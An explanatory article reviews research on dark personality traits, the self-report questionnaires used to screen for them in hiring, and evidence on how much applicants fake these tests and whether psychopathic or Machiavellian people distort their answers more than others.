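# Faking and Detecting Dark Personality Traits in High-Stakes Screening

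## What are dark traits, and why do people screen for them?

Dark traits are personality traits that dispose people to exploit, deceive or hurt others. Psychologists usually study four of them: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and everyday sadism. Paulhus and Williams (2002) named the first three the dark triad in *The Dark Triad of personality*, and researchers who add sadism call the four the dark tetrad. Employers screen for these traits because they want to avoid hiring people who steal, bully or abuse authority. Most of the measures are questionnaires, though, and candidates who want the job have a reason not to answer truthfully.

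### The four traits

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, a craving for admiration, and a feeling of entitlement. The Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the most common measure of the trait, includes the statement "I insist on getting the respect that is due me".

Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people in a calculating way. It comes with a low opinion of human nature and a habit of putting advantage before principle. The psychologist Richard Christie built the first questionnaire to measure it from statements in Machiavelli's books. A typical item is "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there".

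Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of remorse with impulsive, thrill-seeking behaviour (one questionnaire item is "Payback needs to be quick and nasty"). It differs from Machiavellianism mainly in being short-term. People high in psychopathy tend to take immediate rewards and face the consequences later, whereas Machiavellians plot, build alliances and guard their reputations.

Everyday sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering, including suffering that one only watches. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa, 2026) gives the sample item "Watching a fistfight excites me".

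Everyone falls somewhere on a scale for each of these traits, and a word like "psychopath" refers to people above an arbitrary cut-off rather than to a distinct type of person. In *Development of Dark Tetrad Research Forms for the U.S. Air Force*, Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2020) wrote statements for different levels of each trait. For narcissism, "I deserve the best of everything" marks the high end, "I deserve respect, but not more than anybody else" the middle, and "I am not better than anyone else" the low end.

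The traits also overlap. Researchers usually measure overlap with the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). Among the 245 students Paulhus and Williams tested, the correlations between the three triad traits ranged from .25 to .50. If two normally distributed scores correlate at .50, two-thirds of the people who are above average on one are also above average on the other, compared with half if the scores were unrelated. Many researchers attribute the overlap to a shared callousness, but plenty of people are high in one trait and unremarkable in another.

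Psychopathy and narcissism each have two forms. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, describes primary psychopathy as the cold, fearless and domineering side, and people high in it as manipulative and fairly stable emotionally. Secondary psychopathy is the impulsive and hostile side, marked by quick aggression and poor tolerance of stress. Grandiose narcissism is self-assured and showy, while vulnerable narcissism combines entitlement with insecurity and sensitivity to criticism. The dark triad includes only the grandiose form, so a low narcissism score on a triad questionnaire does not rule out the vulnerable one.

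### The questionnaires

Much of the research on faking uses a handful of self-report scales. On each one, people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves.

| Scale | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty Dozen | The dark triad | 12 statements, 4 per trait |
| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | The dark triad | 27 statements, 9 per trait |
| Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) | The dark triad plus sadism | 28 statements, 7 per trait |
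| Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale | Primary and secondary psychopathy, scored separately | 26 statements |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) | Psychopathy in the general population, including charm and fearlessness | Over 100 statements; a short form has 56 |
| Self-Report Psychopathy scale (SRP) | Psychopathy, with items that separated diagnosed psychopaths from other people | 64 statements in its third version |

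The first three instruments were developed because the older ones were too long to combine in one study, as *The Shorter Dark Tetrad for Muslim Societies* describes. The SRP has the same four-part structure as the Psychopathy Checklist, the rating scale that forensic assessors use.

Short scales involve compromises. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, the paper that introduced the SD4, reports that the developers dropped sadism statements about physically hurting people because respondents' answers to them overlapped with their answers on psychopathy. The remaining sadism statements lean towards enjoying watching violence. This separates the two traits more clearly, but a high sadism score may partly reflect a taste for violent films. The developers also printed soft labels above the four groups of statements ("special", "crafty", "wild" and "mean") to make people less defensive. Their respondents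 were students earning course credit, with no job at stake.

### Why employers care

Employers want to know whether a score predicts conduct. A test's criterion validity is the correlation between its scores and an outcome that matters. If applicants' scores on an honesty questionnaire correlate at −.30 with the thefts their employer later records, the questionnaire's criterion validity for theft is −.30.

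*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) covers studies from 1951 to 2011, with 245 independent samples and 43,907 people. Of these samples, 146 included measures of job performance or counterproductive work behaviour, which is conduct that harms an employer or colleagues, such as theft, sabotage or bullying. The table gives the average observed correlations, followed in brackets by estimates of what they would be if the measures contained no random error.

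| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive work behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.06 (−.07) | .20 (.25) |
| Narcissism | −.02 (−.03) | .35 (.43) |
| Psychopathy | −.08 (−.10) | .06 (.07) |

Together, the three traits explained only about 1% of the differences in job performance between workers. They explained more of the differences in misconduct, 28% after correction for error and 16% before it. Employers have only the raw scores, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. Even the largest correlation in the table, .43 for narcissism, is modest for judging an individual. It implies that about 64% of people with above-average narcissism fall in the worse-behaved half of a workforce. For psychopathy, with a correlation of .07, the figure is 52%.

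Some of these figures may be too high. Dark trait questionnaires often contain items about arrests or fights, and similar items can appear in the measures of misconduct, so part of a correlation may come from asking much the same thing twice. The narcissism figure is also based on only nine samples, whose results varied widely.

The psychopathy figure, on the other hand, is probably too low. Many of the people in those samples were police officers, soldiers or prison guards, and O'Boyle and colleagues found that the link between psychopathy and misconduct was weaker in jobs that carry authority. In *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) analysed 166 samples covering 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially lowers task performance and raises counterproductive behaviour. Most of the effects were stronger for secondary psychopathy (impulsive and hostile)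 than for primary psychopathy (cold and controlled). This is a difficulty for anyone screening candidates for senior posts, because the evidence of harm is weaker for the cold, controlled candidates a board would most want to identify. Impulsive, hostile people do visible damage at work but seem less likely to be promoted.

Researchers also disagree about which dark trait matters most. Narcissism dominated in the analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, but *Portrait of a workplace deviant*, a later meta-analysis, ranks Machiavellianism and psychopathy highest among the dark traits. *Portrait of a workplace deviant* also shows that adding the dark triad to the Big Five, the five broad traits of mainstream personality psychology, improves the prediction of misconduct. But Pletzer and Abrahams (2025), in *Personality and job performance*, report that the HEXACO model, which adds a sixth trait called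 honesty-humility, explains more of the variation in job performance than the dark triad does. An employer might therefore do as well or better by measuring honesty directly, if candidates would answer such questions truthfully.

That condition is the weak point of this literature. In every sample that O'Boyle and colleagues included, people rated their own traits, and few of the studies had used the scores to screen anyone. The researchers judged the existing scales inadequate for selecting staff and noted that many of the Machiavellianism and psychopathy items invite socially desirable answers.

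Dark traits could lead to worse harms than theft and bullying. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future, raises the question of who will control transformative AI, on the grounds that people with strong dark traits are plausibly more eager than others to gain power and more likely to keep it. Some people who share this concern have proposed developing measures of these traits that candidates could not manipulate.

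### Faking and self-deception

Someone who gives a flattering answer on a questionnaire may be lying or may believe it. Faking good means deliberately answering to look better than one is. It is the dishonest part of impression management, which is the conscious control of how one appears to others. Impression management also includes harmless acts, such as wearing a suit to an interview. Self-deception means describing oneself in a flattering way and sincerely believing the description.

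Navas and colleagues, drawing on general theories of deception, say that faking depends on capability, motivation and opportunity. Applying for a job gives people a motive to fake, and a questionnaire gives them the opportunity, because they can usually guess how an employer would like them to answer, for example, a question about fistfights. People differ in capability, which here means the ability to recognise the most desirable answer.

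Paulhus and Williams looked for self-deception by testing whether people overrate themselves on things that can be checked. Students rated how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. They also rated their own intelligence and then took an intelligence test. Those higher in narcissism claimed more knowledge than they had (*r* = .17) and overrated their intelligence (.24). Psychopathy was more weakly correlated with overrating intelligence (.14), and Machiavellianism was correlated with neither. The correlations are small, and the students may have been showing off without believing their claims. But they had nothing to gain by exaggerating, so self-deception is the more likely explanation. The result for Machiavellianism fits the older picture of Machiavellians as realistic about themselves.

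Researchers disagree about how well psychopaths know themselves. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the classic clinical description of psychopathy, held that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others see them. *What is malevolence?* cites several newer studies in which people showed at least partial insight into their own dark traits. If those studies are right, many people high in these traits could describe themselves accurately when they have no reason to hide, and anonymous research scores would be informative. But these people would also know what to conceal from an employer. Narcissists who believe their own answers pose a different problem, because methods for catching lies will not detect them.

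### What faking could do to a test

Faking could lower a group's average score, change how the candidates rank, or hide the few people the test was meant to find. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

Researchers usually report a shift in averages as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread). If people average 2.5 on a five-point scale when they answer honestly and 2.0 when they apply for a job, with a standard deviation of 0.5, *d* is 1. For comparison, men outscored women on the SD4's sadism scale by a *d* of 1.07, which puts the average man above roughly 86% of the women.

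A large drop in the average score does not necessarily change who is selected. Suppose three candidates would score 4.5, 3.0 and 2.5 for psychopathy if they answered honestly. If each fakes a score half a point lower, the order stays the same, and an employer who rejects the highest scorer still rejects the right person. But an employer with a fixed cut-off of 4.2 would now let the first candidate through with a score of 4.0.

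But candidates may fake by different amounts. If the one at 3.0 lowers their score by a full point and the others answer honestly, the lower two change places. Enough such swaps will weaken the test's criterion validity, even if the highest scorer still ranks first.

The worst case for a screener is that the people highest in the trait also fake the most. If the candidate at 4.5 faked down to 2.0 while the other two answered honestly, the most dangerous of the three would look the safest. Figures for a whole group can miss this because such people are rare. The share of a group that truly has a trait is called the trait's base rate. *What is malevolence?* puts psychopathy, as a diagnostic category, at 2% or more of the general population. At 2%, a pool of 1,000 applicants would contain 20 such people. A test that flags 15 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 75%. If it also clears 882 of the 980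 harmless applicants, its specificity is 90%. If only those 20 people fake, each lowering their score by 2.5 points, and the test then flags just 2 of them, sensitivity falls to 10%. Specificity stays at 90%, and the average score of the 1,000 applicants drops by only 0.05.

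## How far can people lower their dark trait scores when they want a job?

People can lower their scores on most dark trait questionnaires. How much they can lower them depends on the trait and, to a surprising degree, on the questionnaire's wording. Most of the evidence comes from instructed faking studies, which compare people's honest answers with those they give when a researcher tells them to look good or bad. These experiments show what people are able to do. Applicant faking, which is distortion by real candidates during selection, is harder to study because nobody knows how the candidates would have answered with nothing at stake.

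### Faking on instruction

*How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) pooled the experiments that told people to fake their answers on psychopathy measures. When people tried to look good, their scores fell by a *d* of 0.40, which puts the average faker below about 66% of honest respondents. When they tried to look bad, their scores rose by a *d* of 1.88, which puts the average faker above about 97% of honest respondents.

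This imbalance probably arises partly because most people's honest answers already put them near the bottom of the psychopathy scale. In one later experiment, honest students averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the average student's score could fall by at most 0.87 points but rise by as much as 3.13. Someone with an honest score of 4.5 could drop by 3.5 points. The pooled figure of 0.40 therefore mostly describes people with low honest scores, and a highly psychopathic candidate may be able to lower their score by more.

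Walker and colleagues also report results separately for the two sides of psychopathy. Under faking good, primary psychopathy (callous and manipulative) fell by 0.56 and secondary psychopathy (impulsive and antisocial) fell by 0.96. Both drops are larger than the 0.40 for total scores, which would be impossible within a single group of people if the total were simply the sum of the two. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the two standard deviations added together, so the total would have to fall by at least 0.56. If the two parts had equal spreads and correlated at .40, it would fall by about 0.9.

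The three figures can all be right because they come from separate analyses of different sets of studies and questionnaires. Some total scores also include traits outside the two halves. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, for example, counts charm and fearlessness towards psychopathy, and a candidate who wants to look confident may raise their scores on those traits while lowering their score on callousness.

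Walker and colleagues found 13 instructed faking studies for psychopathy, but only four for Machiavellianism and two for narcissism, which were too few to pool. The results for these two traits were inconsistent, and several scores moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

### One experiment, several questionnaires

A larger experiment helps explain the inconsistency. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, randomly divided 834 psychology undergraduates into six groups. Half of the students rated themselves. The other half rated a friend of their own age and sex, to provide an informant report (a personality rating made by someone who knows the person). Within each half, one group answered honestly, one imagined that they (or the friend) badly wanted a job, and one imagined a job that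 they (or the friend) wanted to avoid.

The students completed the Dirty Dozen and a 19-item version of the Levenson psychopathy scale, which splits the callous, manipulative side into egocentricity and callousness. They also completed the Pathological Narcissism Inventory (PNI), which covers both grandiose and vulnerable narcissism, and the Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory (FFMI), which builds a Machiavellian profile from ordinary personality traits. The table shows the average scores of the honest and "look good" groups. The values of *d* were calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations, and a few of the effect sizes Walker and MacCann report are larger.

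| Scale | Self, honest | Self, look good | *d* | Friend, honest | Friend, look good | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, Dirty Dozen (5-point) | 2.65 | 2.19 | −0.5 | 2.30 | 1.88 | −0.5 |
| Grandiose narcissism, PNI (6-point) | 3.26 | 3.20 | −0.1 | 3.03 | 2.93 | −0.2 |
| Vulnerable narcissism, PNI (6-point) | 2.76 | 1.91 | −1.2 | 2.70 | 1.96 | −1.2 |
| Machiavellianism, Dirty Dozen (5-point) | 2.21 | 1.71 | −0.6 | 1.99 | 1.47 | −0.7 |
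| Machiavellianism, FFMI (5-point) | 2.96 | 3.44 | +1.5 | 3.10 | 3.31 | +0.6 |
| Psychopathy, Dirty Dozen (5-point) | 1.87 | 1.33 | −0.8 | 1.73 | 1.22 | −0.9 |
| Egocentricity, Levenson (4-point) | 1.84 | 1.67 | −0.3 | 1.94 | 1.43 | −0.9 |
| Callousness, Levenson (4-point) | 1.66 | 1.47 | −0.3 | 1.83 | 1.36 | −0.9 |
| Antisocial behaviour, Levenson (4-point) | 2.32 | 1.59 | −1.1 | 2.08 | 1.44 | −1.2 |

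The two Machiavellianism scales moved in opposite directions. On the Dirty Dozen, people rate statements such as "I tend to manipulate others to get my way", which no sensible applicant would endorse. The FFMI includes "I work hard to pursue my goals" and "I like to carefully consider the consequences before I make a decision". Machiavellian people would agree with these, but so would conscientious people who don't manipulate others. Walker and MacCann note that FFMI scores correlate at .44 to .48 with self-discipline, competence and striving for achievement, and that people exaggerate these qualities when they want to impress. Students who wanted to avoid the job lowered their FFMI scores from 2.96 to 2.37. An employer who used this inventory to reject Machiavellians would reject many of the keenest applicants.

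Narcissism shows a similar split. Students who wanted the job hid the insecurity and neediness of vulnerable narcissism, but their grandiose narcissism scores barely changed, presumably because a claim like "I can usually talk my way out of anything" does not sound like a reason to reject someone.

On the Levenson scale, the self-raters lowered their scores for antisocial behaviour far more than those for callousness or egocentricity. They may have had more room to do so, since their honest scores for antisocial behaviour were the highest of the three. An item such as "I find myself in the same kinds of trouble time after time" is also an obvious one to deny. Faking also blurred the distinction between callousness and antisocial behaviour, the two sides of psychopathy. The two correlated at only .17 among honest self-raters but at .54 among those trying to look good, probably because both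 scores partly reflected how hard each student was trying to make a good impression. Faked answers would therefore make it harder for a screener to tell cold, controlled candidates from impulsive ones.

The students who rated a friend distorted their answers about as much as those who rated themselves, but they lowered egocentricity and callousness considerably more. So asking an acquaintance instead of the candidate does not remove the problem if the acquaintance wants the candidate to succeed. It is less clear how often informants would want this. Walker and MacCann suggest that some would do a friend a favour hoping to have it returned, and that an employer might write a glowing report to get rid of a difficult member of staff. But most informants gain nothing directly from lying. The experiment did not pair each self-rater with someone who knew them, so it cannot show whether informants'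 ratings were more accurate than self-ratings.

### The same people, honest and faking

In that experiment, different people answered under each instruction. Dinić and Bošković (2026), in *Fake Good in the Dark Tetrad*, instead had the same 104 people in Serbia take the Short Dark Tetrad twice. They asked participants, in random order, to answer honestly and to answer as if applying for a job. When people faked, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their narcissism scores rose, and their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same.

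This is one of the few faking experiments to include sadism, and participants evidently recognised that enjoying cruelty looks bad. Narcissism scores rose, whereas grandiose narcissism scores stayed flat in the student experiment. Dolan (2026), in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*, explains that people often see self-confidence and assertiveness as assets at work. For Machiavellianism, the researchers suggest that newer questionnaires ask largely about planning and emotional control, which candidates see no need to hide. They also suggest that participants were already masking the trait when they were supposed to be answering honestly.

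People who scored higher on Machiavellianism when answering honestly also exaggerated their warmth and cooperativeness less when they faked. The researchers attribute this to Machiavellians wanting to stay believable. The study can't settle that, because it included only 87 women and 17 men, mostly young, and offered no real job. But its results for the four traits fit the student experiment. In both, people suppressed cruelty and callousness and kept or emphasized anything that could look like ambition.

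### What this does to a cut-off

Suppose an employer screens with the Dirty Dozen psychopathy scale and sets the cut-off one standard deviation above the honest average. Walker and MacCann's honest self-raters averaged 1.87 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the cut-off is 2.58. If scores are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of honest respondents lie above it. The students who were trying to look good averaged 1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.67. For them the cut-off lies (2.58 − 1.33) / 0.67 = 1.87 standard deviations above the average, and only about 3% exceed it. Out of 1,000 honest candidates the employer would flag about 160, and out of 1,000 candidates trying to look good about 30. (The percentages are approximate, because faked scores bunch up near the bottom of the scale.)

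The employer could lower the cut-off to 2.00, which would again flag about 16% of the candidates trying to look good, but also about 43% of the honest ones. When some candidates fake and others do not, any single cut-off flags a larger share of the honest ones.

The FFMI has the reverse problem. A cut-off one standard deviation above the average honest score is 3.35, and about 64% of the students trying to look good would exceed it.

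### What real applicants do

Real applicants might fake less than students who pretend to apply for a job, because real applicants have to worry about getting caught. Or they might fake more, because they need the income.

Applicants describe themselves more favourably than non-applicants on ordinary personality traits. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) pooled 33 comparisons and found that applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (*d* = 0.45) and emotional stability (0.44), and only slightly higher on openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). The pattern was different for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that candidates adjust their answers to the work. But applicants and non-applicants are different people, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in personality.

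Researchers can avoid that difficulty by testing the same people twice, once as applicants and once when nothing depends on the result. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 such studies. People gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants, and their scores were slightly less spread out. The ranking of people did not break down, and was if anything more consistent in the high-stakes setting.

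However, the shift was larger and the ranking less stable when people took the test as applicants first and with nothing at stake later. That order is closer to real hiring, where most candidates first see the questionnaire when they want the job. People who have already answered honestly may also feel bound by those answers.

Candidates can vary a lot in how much they fake, which an average can hide. *Do applicants fake?* describes a study in which job applicants retook the same questionnaire honestly after they had applied. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when they applied, depending on how large a change the researcher counted as faking. Because the rest had not, applicants' ranks changed enough to affect who would be hired. Rosse and colleagues (1998) likewise found that applicants distorted their answers more than people already in the job did, and that some applicants distorted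 theirs much more than others.

*Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* (Hogan, Barrett and Hogan, 2007) reports the best-known evidence on the other side. The study followed 5,266 people who reapplied for the same job six months after an employer rejected them. They had good reason to improve their answers, but no more than 5.2% raised their score on any scale, and scores were as likely to get worse as better. This is good evidence that rejected candidates do not become better at faking on their own, but weak evidence that they were honest, because they wanted the job both times. Someone who exaggerated the first time and repeated the same answers would show no change.

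Far fewer researchers have tested real applicants on dark traits. Anglim and colleagues (2017) came close in a large study comparing applicants and non-applicants on the HEXACO inventory. Applicants scored higher (*d* = 0.86) on honesty-humility, the trait most directly opposed to the dark triad, so the average applicant scored above about 80% of non-applicants. This difference is nearly twice the one other researchers found for conscientiousness. Anglim and colleagues also retested some applicants later to check that the difference came from the situation and not from the kind of people who apply.

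At least one study has given a dark triad questionnaire to real applicants. In *The Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Triad*, Grigoraș, Butucescu and colleagues (2020) compared them with a low-stakes sample. Psychopathy scores averaged 24.0 in the low-stakes sample and 14.6 among the applicants, where the lowest possible score is 9. This difference (*d* of about 1.9) is far larger than the one found in students instructed to fake. It was about 1.0 for Machiavellianism and only 0.3 for narcissism. A psychopathy cut-off one standard deviation above the low-stakes average would flag almost none of the applicants. Because the two samples contained different people, faking may not explain the whole gap, but it would be surprising if the applicants were really so much less psychopathic.

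Internal consistency, a measure of how closely the items in a scale agree with one another (1 is perfect), was also lower among applicants, at .65 compared with .82 in the low-stakes sample for psychopathy and .60 compared with .83 for narcissism. More than half of the statements worked differently in the two samples. For example, whether someone agreed that "It's not wise to tell your secrets" was moderately informative about Machiavellianism in the low-stakes sample but almost uninformative among applicants.

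Some of the blunt psychopathy statements became more informative. So few applicants admitted any sympathy for "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" that those who did stood out sharply. But a screener cannot tell from the questionnaire alone whether these applicants are the most psychopathic or just the most candid.

### When faking changes the ranking

If everyone's score falls by the same amount, criterion validity stays the same, as does the ranking, because subtracting a constant does not change a correlation. For example, four employees might have honest psychopathy scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and later commit 0, 2, 1 and 3 acts of misconduct, respectively. The correlation between score and misconduct is .80, and it is still .80 if all four fake their scores down by one point. If only the last employee fakes, from 5 down to 2, the correlation becomes −.13, and the employee with the most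 misconduct is tied for the lowest score.

It is nearly impossible for all candidates to lower their dark trait scores by the same amount, because the scales have a minimum score and the candidates whom the test is meant to find have the most room to drop. Candidates who fake their way to the minimum also can't be told apart by score from those who got there honestly.

How much validity a test loses depends mainly on how well candidates' faked scores track their honest ones. If the amount of faking is otherwise unrelated to later conduct, the arithmetic is simple:

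validity among applicants = validity among honest respondents × correlation between honest and applicant scores

If a test has a validity of .30 when people answer honestly, and their honest scores correlate .70 with their scores as applicants, its validity among applicants is .21 (.30 × .70). Validity falls below .21 if the people who distort their answers most also behave worst later.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) measured how much faking reduces the validity of Big Five tests. They compared 80 pairs of samples, each with one group that answered honestly and one that had a motive to fake. The motivated group had been instructed to fake in 55 pairs and consisted of real applicants in the other 25. Its scores correlated less strongly with the outcome, by an average of 0.05 to 0.08 depending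 on the trait, and the tests kept 64% to 72% of their validity. Validity fell among both real applicants and instructed fakers. Speer and colleagues conclude that the tests generally remained useful, but they warn employers against relying on results from current staff, who have less reason to impress because they already have the job.

Loy, Christiansen and colleagues estimate a larger loss of validity in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*. When they compared separate sets of studies, average validity was .17 with low stakes and .13 with high stakes, a loss of about a quarter. In matched studies, it fell from .27 to .12, a loss of more than half. Matched comparisons are normally better evidence because they hold more constant between the two settings. In both meta-analyses, faking reduces validity without eliminating it, but the results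 differ on whether a test keeps most of its value or less than half.

No comparable estimate exists for dark traits, so Speer and colleagues' figures can only serve as an analogy. In the meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues, narcissism had the strongest link to workplace misconduct, with an observed correlation of .35. If faking reduced that correlation by the same proportion as in Speer and colleagues' figures, it would fall to about .24. Among people with above-average narcissism scores, the proportion in the worse-behaved half of the workforce would drop from about 61% to 58%.

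Psychopathy scores drop much further among applicants than narcissism scores do, perhaps because candidates have little wish to hide the grandiose side of narcissism. But Grigoraș and colleagues compared only how applicants and non-applicants answered, so their study doesn't show whether the applicants' scores would have predicted how they later behaved at work.

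## Do psychopathic and Machiavellian people fake tests better than others?

There is little evidence that people high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism are more skilled at faking tests than other people, even though deceit is part of both traits. They do lie more often, but the difference is modest. They also say they are more willing to fake a test when it would benefit them, though researchers have hardly tested this with real incentives to look good. Most studies identify psychopathic people by asking them about their own traits, so the research may miss the people who hide those traits best.

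### How often they lie

Jones and Paulhus (2017), in *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, gave 1,750 people opportunities to be dishonest and recorded what they did. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for online tasks. They rated their own dark traits, mostly on the Short Dark Triad.

Three of the five experiments used a virtual coin. Participants called heads or tails, pressed a button to flip, and expected a bonus for a correct call. In the instructions, Jones and Paulhus told them that a software glitch let people flip more than once, and asked them to flip only once to be fair. The flips were rigged so that everyone lost the first two and won the third, and Jones and Paulhus counted anyone who flipped again as a cheat.

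In the second experiment, some participants also read a warning that the researchers would run random checks and reject the work of anyone who flipped twice. Rejections damage a worker's reputation on the site. In the third experiment, some participants first watched a foreign-language interview while trying to ignore the English subtitles. The researchers expected this to wear down their self-control.

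In the fourth experiment, participants could cheat only by lying outright. They played five rounds of a game in which they picked one of three doors, and everyone won exactly one round. The researchers said they could not link the game to people's payment accounts, so participants had to report their own wins on a separate page. The fifth experiment repeated Paulhus and Williams's overclaiming test, which mixed invented items with real ones, but anonymously and online.

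| Experiment | People | Share who cheated | Machiavellianism (*r*) | Narcissism (*r*) | Psychopathy (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, little risk | 292 | 13% | .18 | .21 | .23 |
| Coin flip, no warning | 441 in both conditions | 17% | .21 | not significant | .17 |
| Coin flip, warning of checks | 441 in both conditions | 10% | .05 | .10 | .15 |
| Coin flip, some people tired first | 501 | 20–22% | .13 | .15 | .14 |
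| False report of winnings | 254 | 8% | .24 | .05 | .24 |
| Overclaiming knowledge | 262 | – | .05 | .18 | .11 |

These correlations are small. In the first experiment, a correlation of .23 implies that about 20% of people one standard deviation above average in psychopathy cheated, compared with about 6% of those one standard deviation below. Most people with high scores flipped once, as asked.

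Jones and Paulhus conclude that psychopathic people cheat whatever the risk, whereas Machiavellians hold back when they might get caught. That fits how the two traits are usually described, but the evidence is weak. When participants were warned, psychopathy correlated with cheating at .15 and Machiavellianism at .05, a difference that was only marginally significant. Machiavellian participants cheated more after the tiring task, as the researchers had predicted. But other psychologists have questioned whether such tasks reliably weaken self-control, and Jones and Paulhus acknowledge the dispute.

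Faking a questionnaire most resembles the false report of winnings, because both involve making an untrue written statement to someone who controls a reward and can't easily check. Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted this lie, but narcissism did not. Narcissism was the main predictor of overclaiming in private, with nobody to impress, which supports the view that narcissists tend to believe their own exaggerations. However, only 21 people lied about their winnings, and each extra win was worth five cents. The lie also took no skill, because participants only had to type a larger number, while a job applicant has to work out which answers an employer wants.

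### Whether they distort their answers

Many personality tests include a validity scale, a set of questions meant to detect distorted answers on the rest of the test. The questions cover virtues that hardly anyone has, such as always being polite, even to unpleasant people, if the scale is for detecting faking good, or symptoms that hardly anyone has if it is for detecting faking bad. If psychopathic people distorted their answers more than others, one might expect them to score higher on these scales.

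*The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) combined 45 studies that had given people both a psychopathy questionnaire and a validity scale. Most of the original papers had not reported the correlation, so Ray and colleagues requested it from the original researchers. Overall, psychopathy correlated −.11 with faking good and .27 with faking bad. The correlation with faking good was −.16 for the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy and zero for the callous, manipulative side. People who reported more psychopathic traits tended to describe themselves slightly less favourably, and to report more implausible symptoms, than people who reported fewer.

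Ray and colleagues take this as a sign that psychopathic people are often willing to admit unflattering traits. But faking could also produce a negative correlation. A person who hides their psychopathy lowers their psychopathy score and, by claiming unlikely virtues, raises their faking-good score.

Verschuere and colleagues (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *The inverse relation between psychopathy and faking good*, using data from 675 people. They measured how strongly psychopathy scores correlated with alcohol and drug abuse, indirect aggression and delinquency, before and after statistically controlling for faking good. If a faking-good scale measures distortion, controlling for it should make the psychopathy scores more accurate and the correlations stronger.

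Suppose psychopathy scores correlate .30 with delinquency and −.40 with a faking-good scale. If the scale measures only distortion and is uncorrelated with delinquency, controlling for it raises the correlation between psychopathy and delinquency from .30 to .33. But the scale might instead measure a real difference in character, because people who break rules are telling the truth when they deny being exceptionally virtuous. If it correlates −.30 with delinquency for that reason, controlling for it lowers the correlation between psychopathy and delinquency from .30 to .21.

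Verschuere and colleagues found that the correlations became weaker. They conclude that a low faking-good score partly reflects the disregard for social conventions that is part of psychopathy. This is reasonable, but participants also reported their own drug use and delinquency. Someone who hid their psychopathy would probably have hidden those too, and looked like an ordinary law-abiding person.

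Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Does Response Distortion Statistically Affect the Relations Between Self-Report Psychopathy Measures and External Criteria?*, used outcomes that did not come from questionnaires. The 1,661 participants were offenders in prison or in court-ordered drug treatment. The outcomes included ratings on the Psychopathy Checklist, which draws on an interview and official files, disciplinary records, and a laboratory test of impulse control. Seven questionnaire scores, six validity scales and nine outcomes gave 378 combinations to test.

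They ran two tests on each combination. In the moderation test, they checked whether a questionnaire predicted the outcome less well among people with high validity scale scores. Only 12 of the 378 results (3%) supported the idea that distortion reduces validity, and simulated data with no real effect produced significant results about 5% of the time. In the suppression test, they checked, as Verschuere and colleagues had, whether removing the influence of the validity scale strengthened the prediction. Here 65 results (17%) supported the idea, well above the 2.5% expected by chance.

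The exceptions were concentrated in two parts of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory: fearless dominance, which covers social boldness and immunity to stress, and coldheartedness. For fearless dominance, 25 of the 54 suppression tests were positive. The effects were small, and Watts and colleagues suggest that faking-good scales partly measure real emotional stability. Once that stability is removed from fearless dominance, the remainder is more closely tied to antisocial behaviour. Still, the exceptions involve the bold, unemotional traits that are hardest to distinguish from confidence, so they deserve more attention from someone screening senior candidates than one would expect from the overall 83%.

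There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the negative results. The questionnaires correlated at most .15 with symptoms of antisocial personality disorder, so there was very little validity for distortion to reduce on that outcome. The tests also depend on the validity scales' ability to detect distortion. A person who faked without raising their score on any of the six scales would look honest in all 378 combinations. Scott Lilienfeld, a co-author of both this paper and the meta-analysis by Ray and colleagues, also helped develop the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, one of the questionnaires that the two papers defend.

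The participants in these studies had little reason to fake. Ray and colleagues' data came from confidential and often anonymous research, and the answers of the offenders in Watts and colleagues' study could not affect their parole or treatment. The findings therefore show that psychopathic people don't distort their answers out of habit, which is useful to researchers who rely on anonymous questionnaires. They are much weaker evidence of how psychopathic people answer when they want a job.

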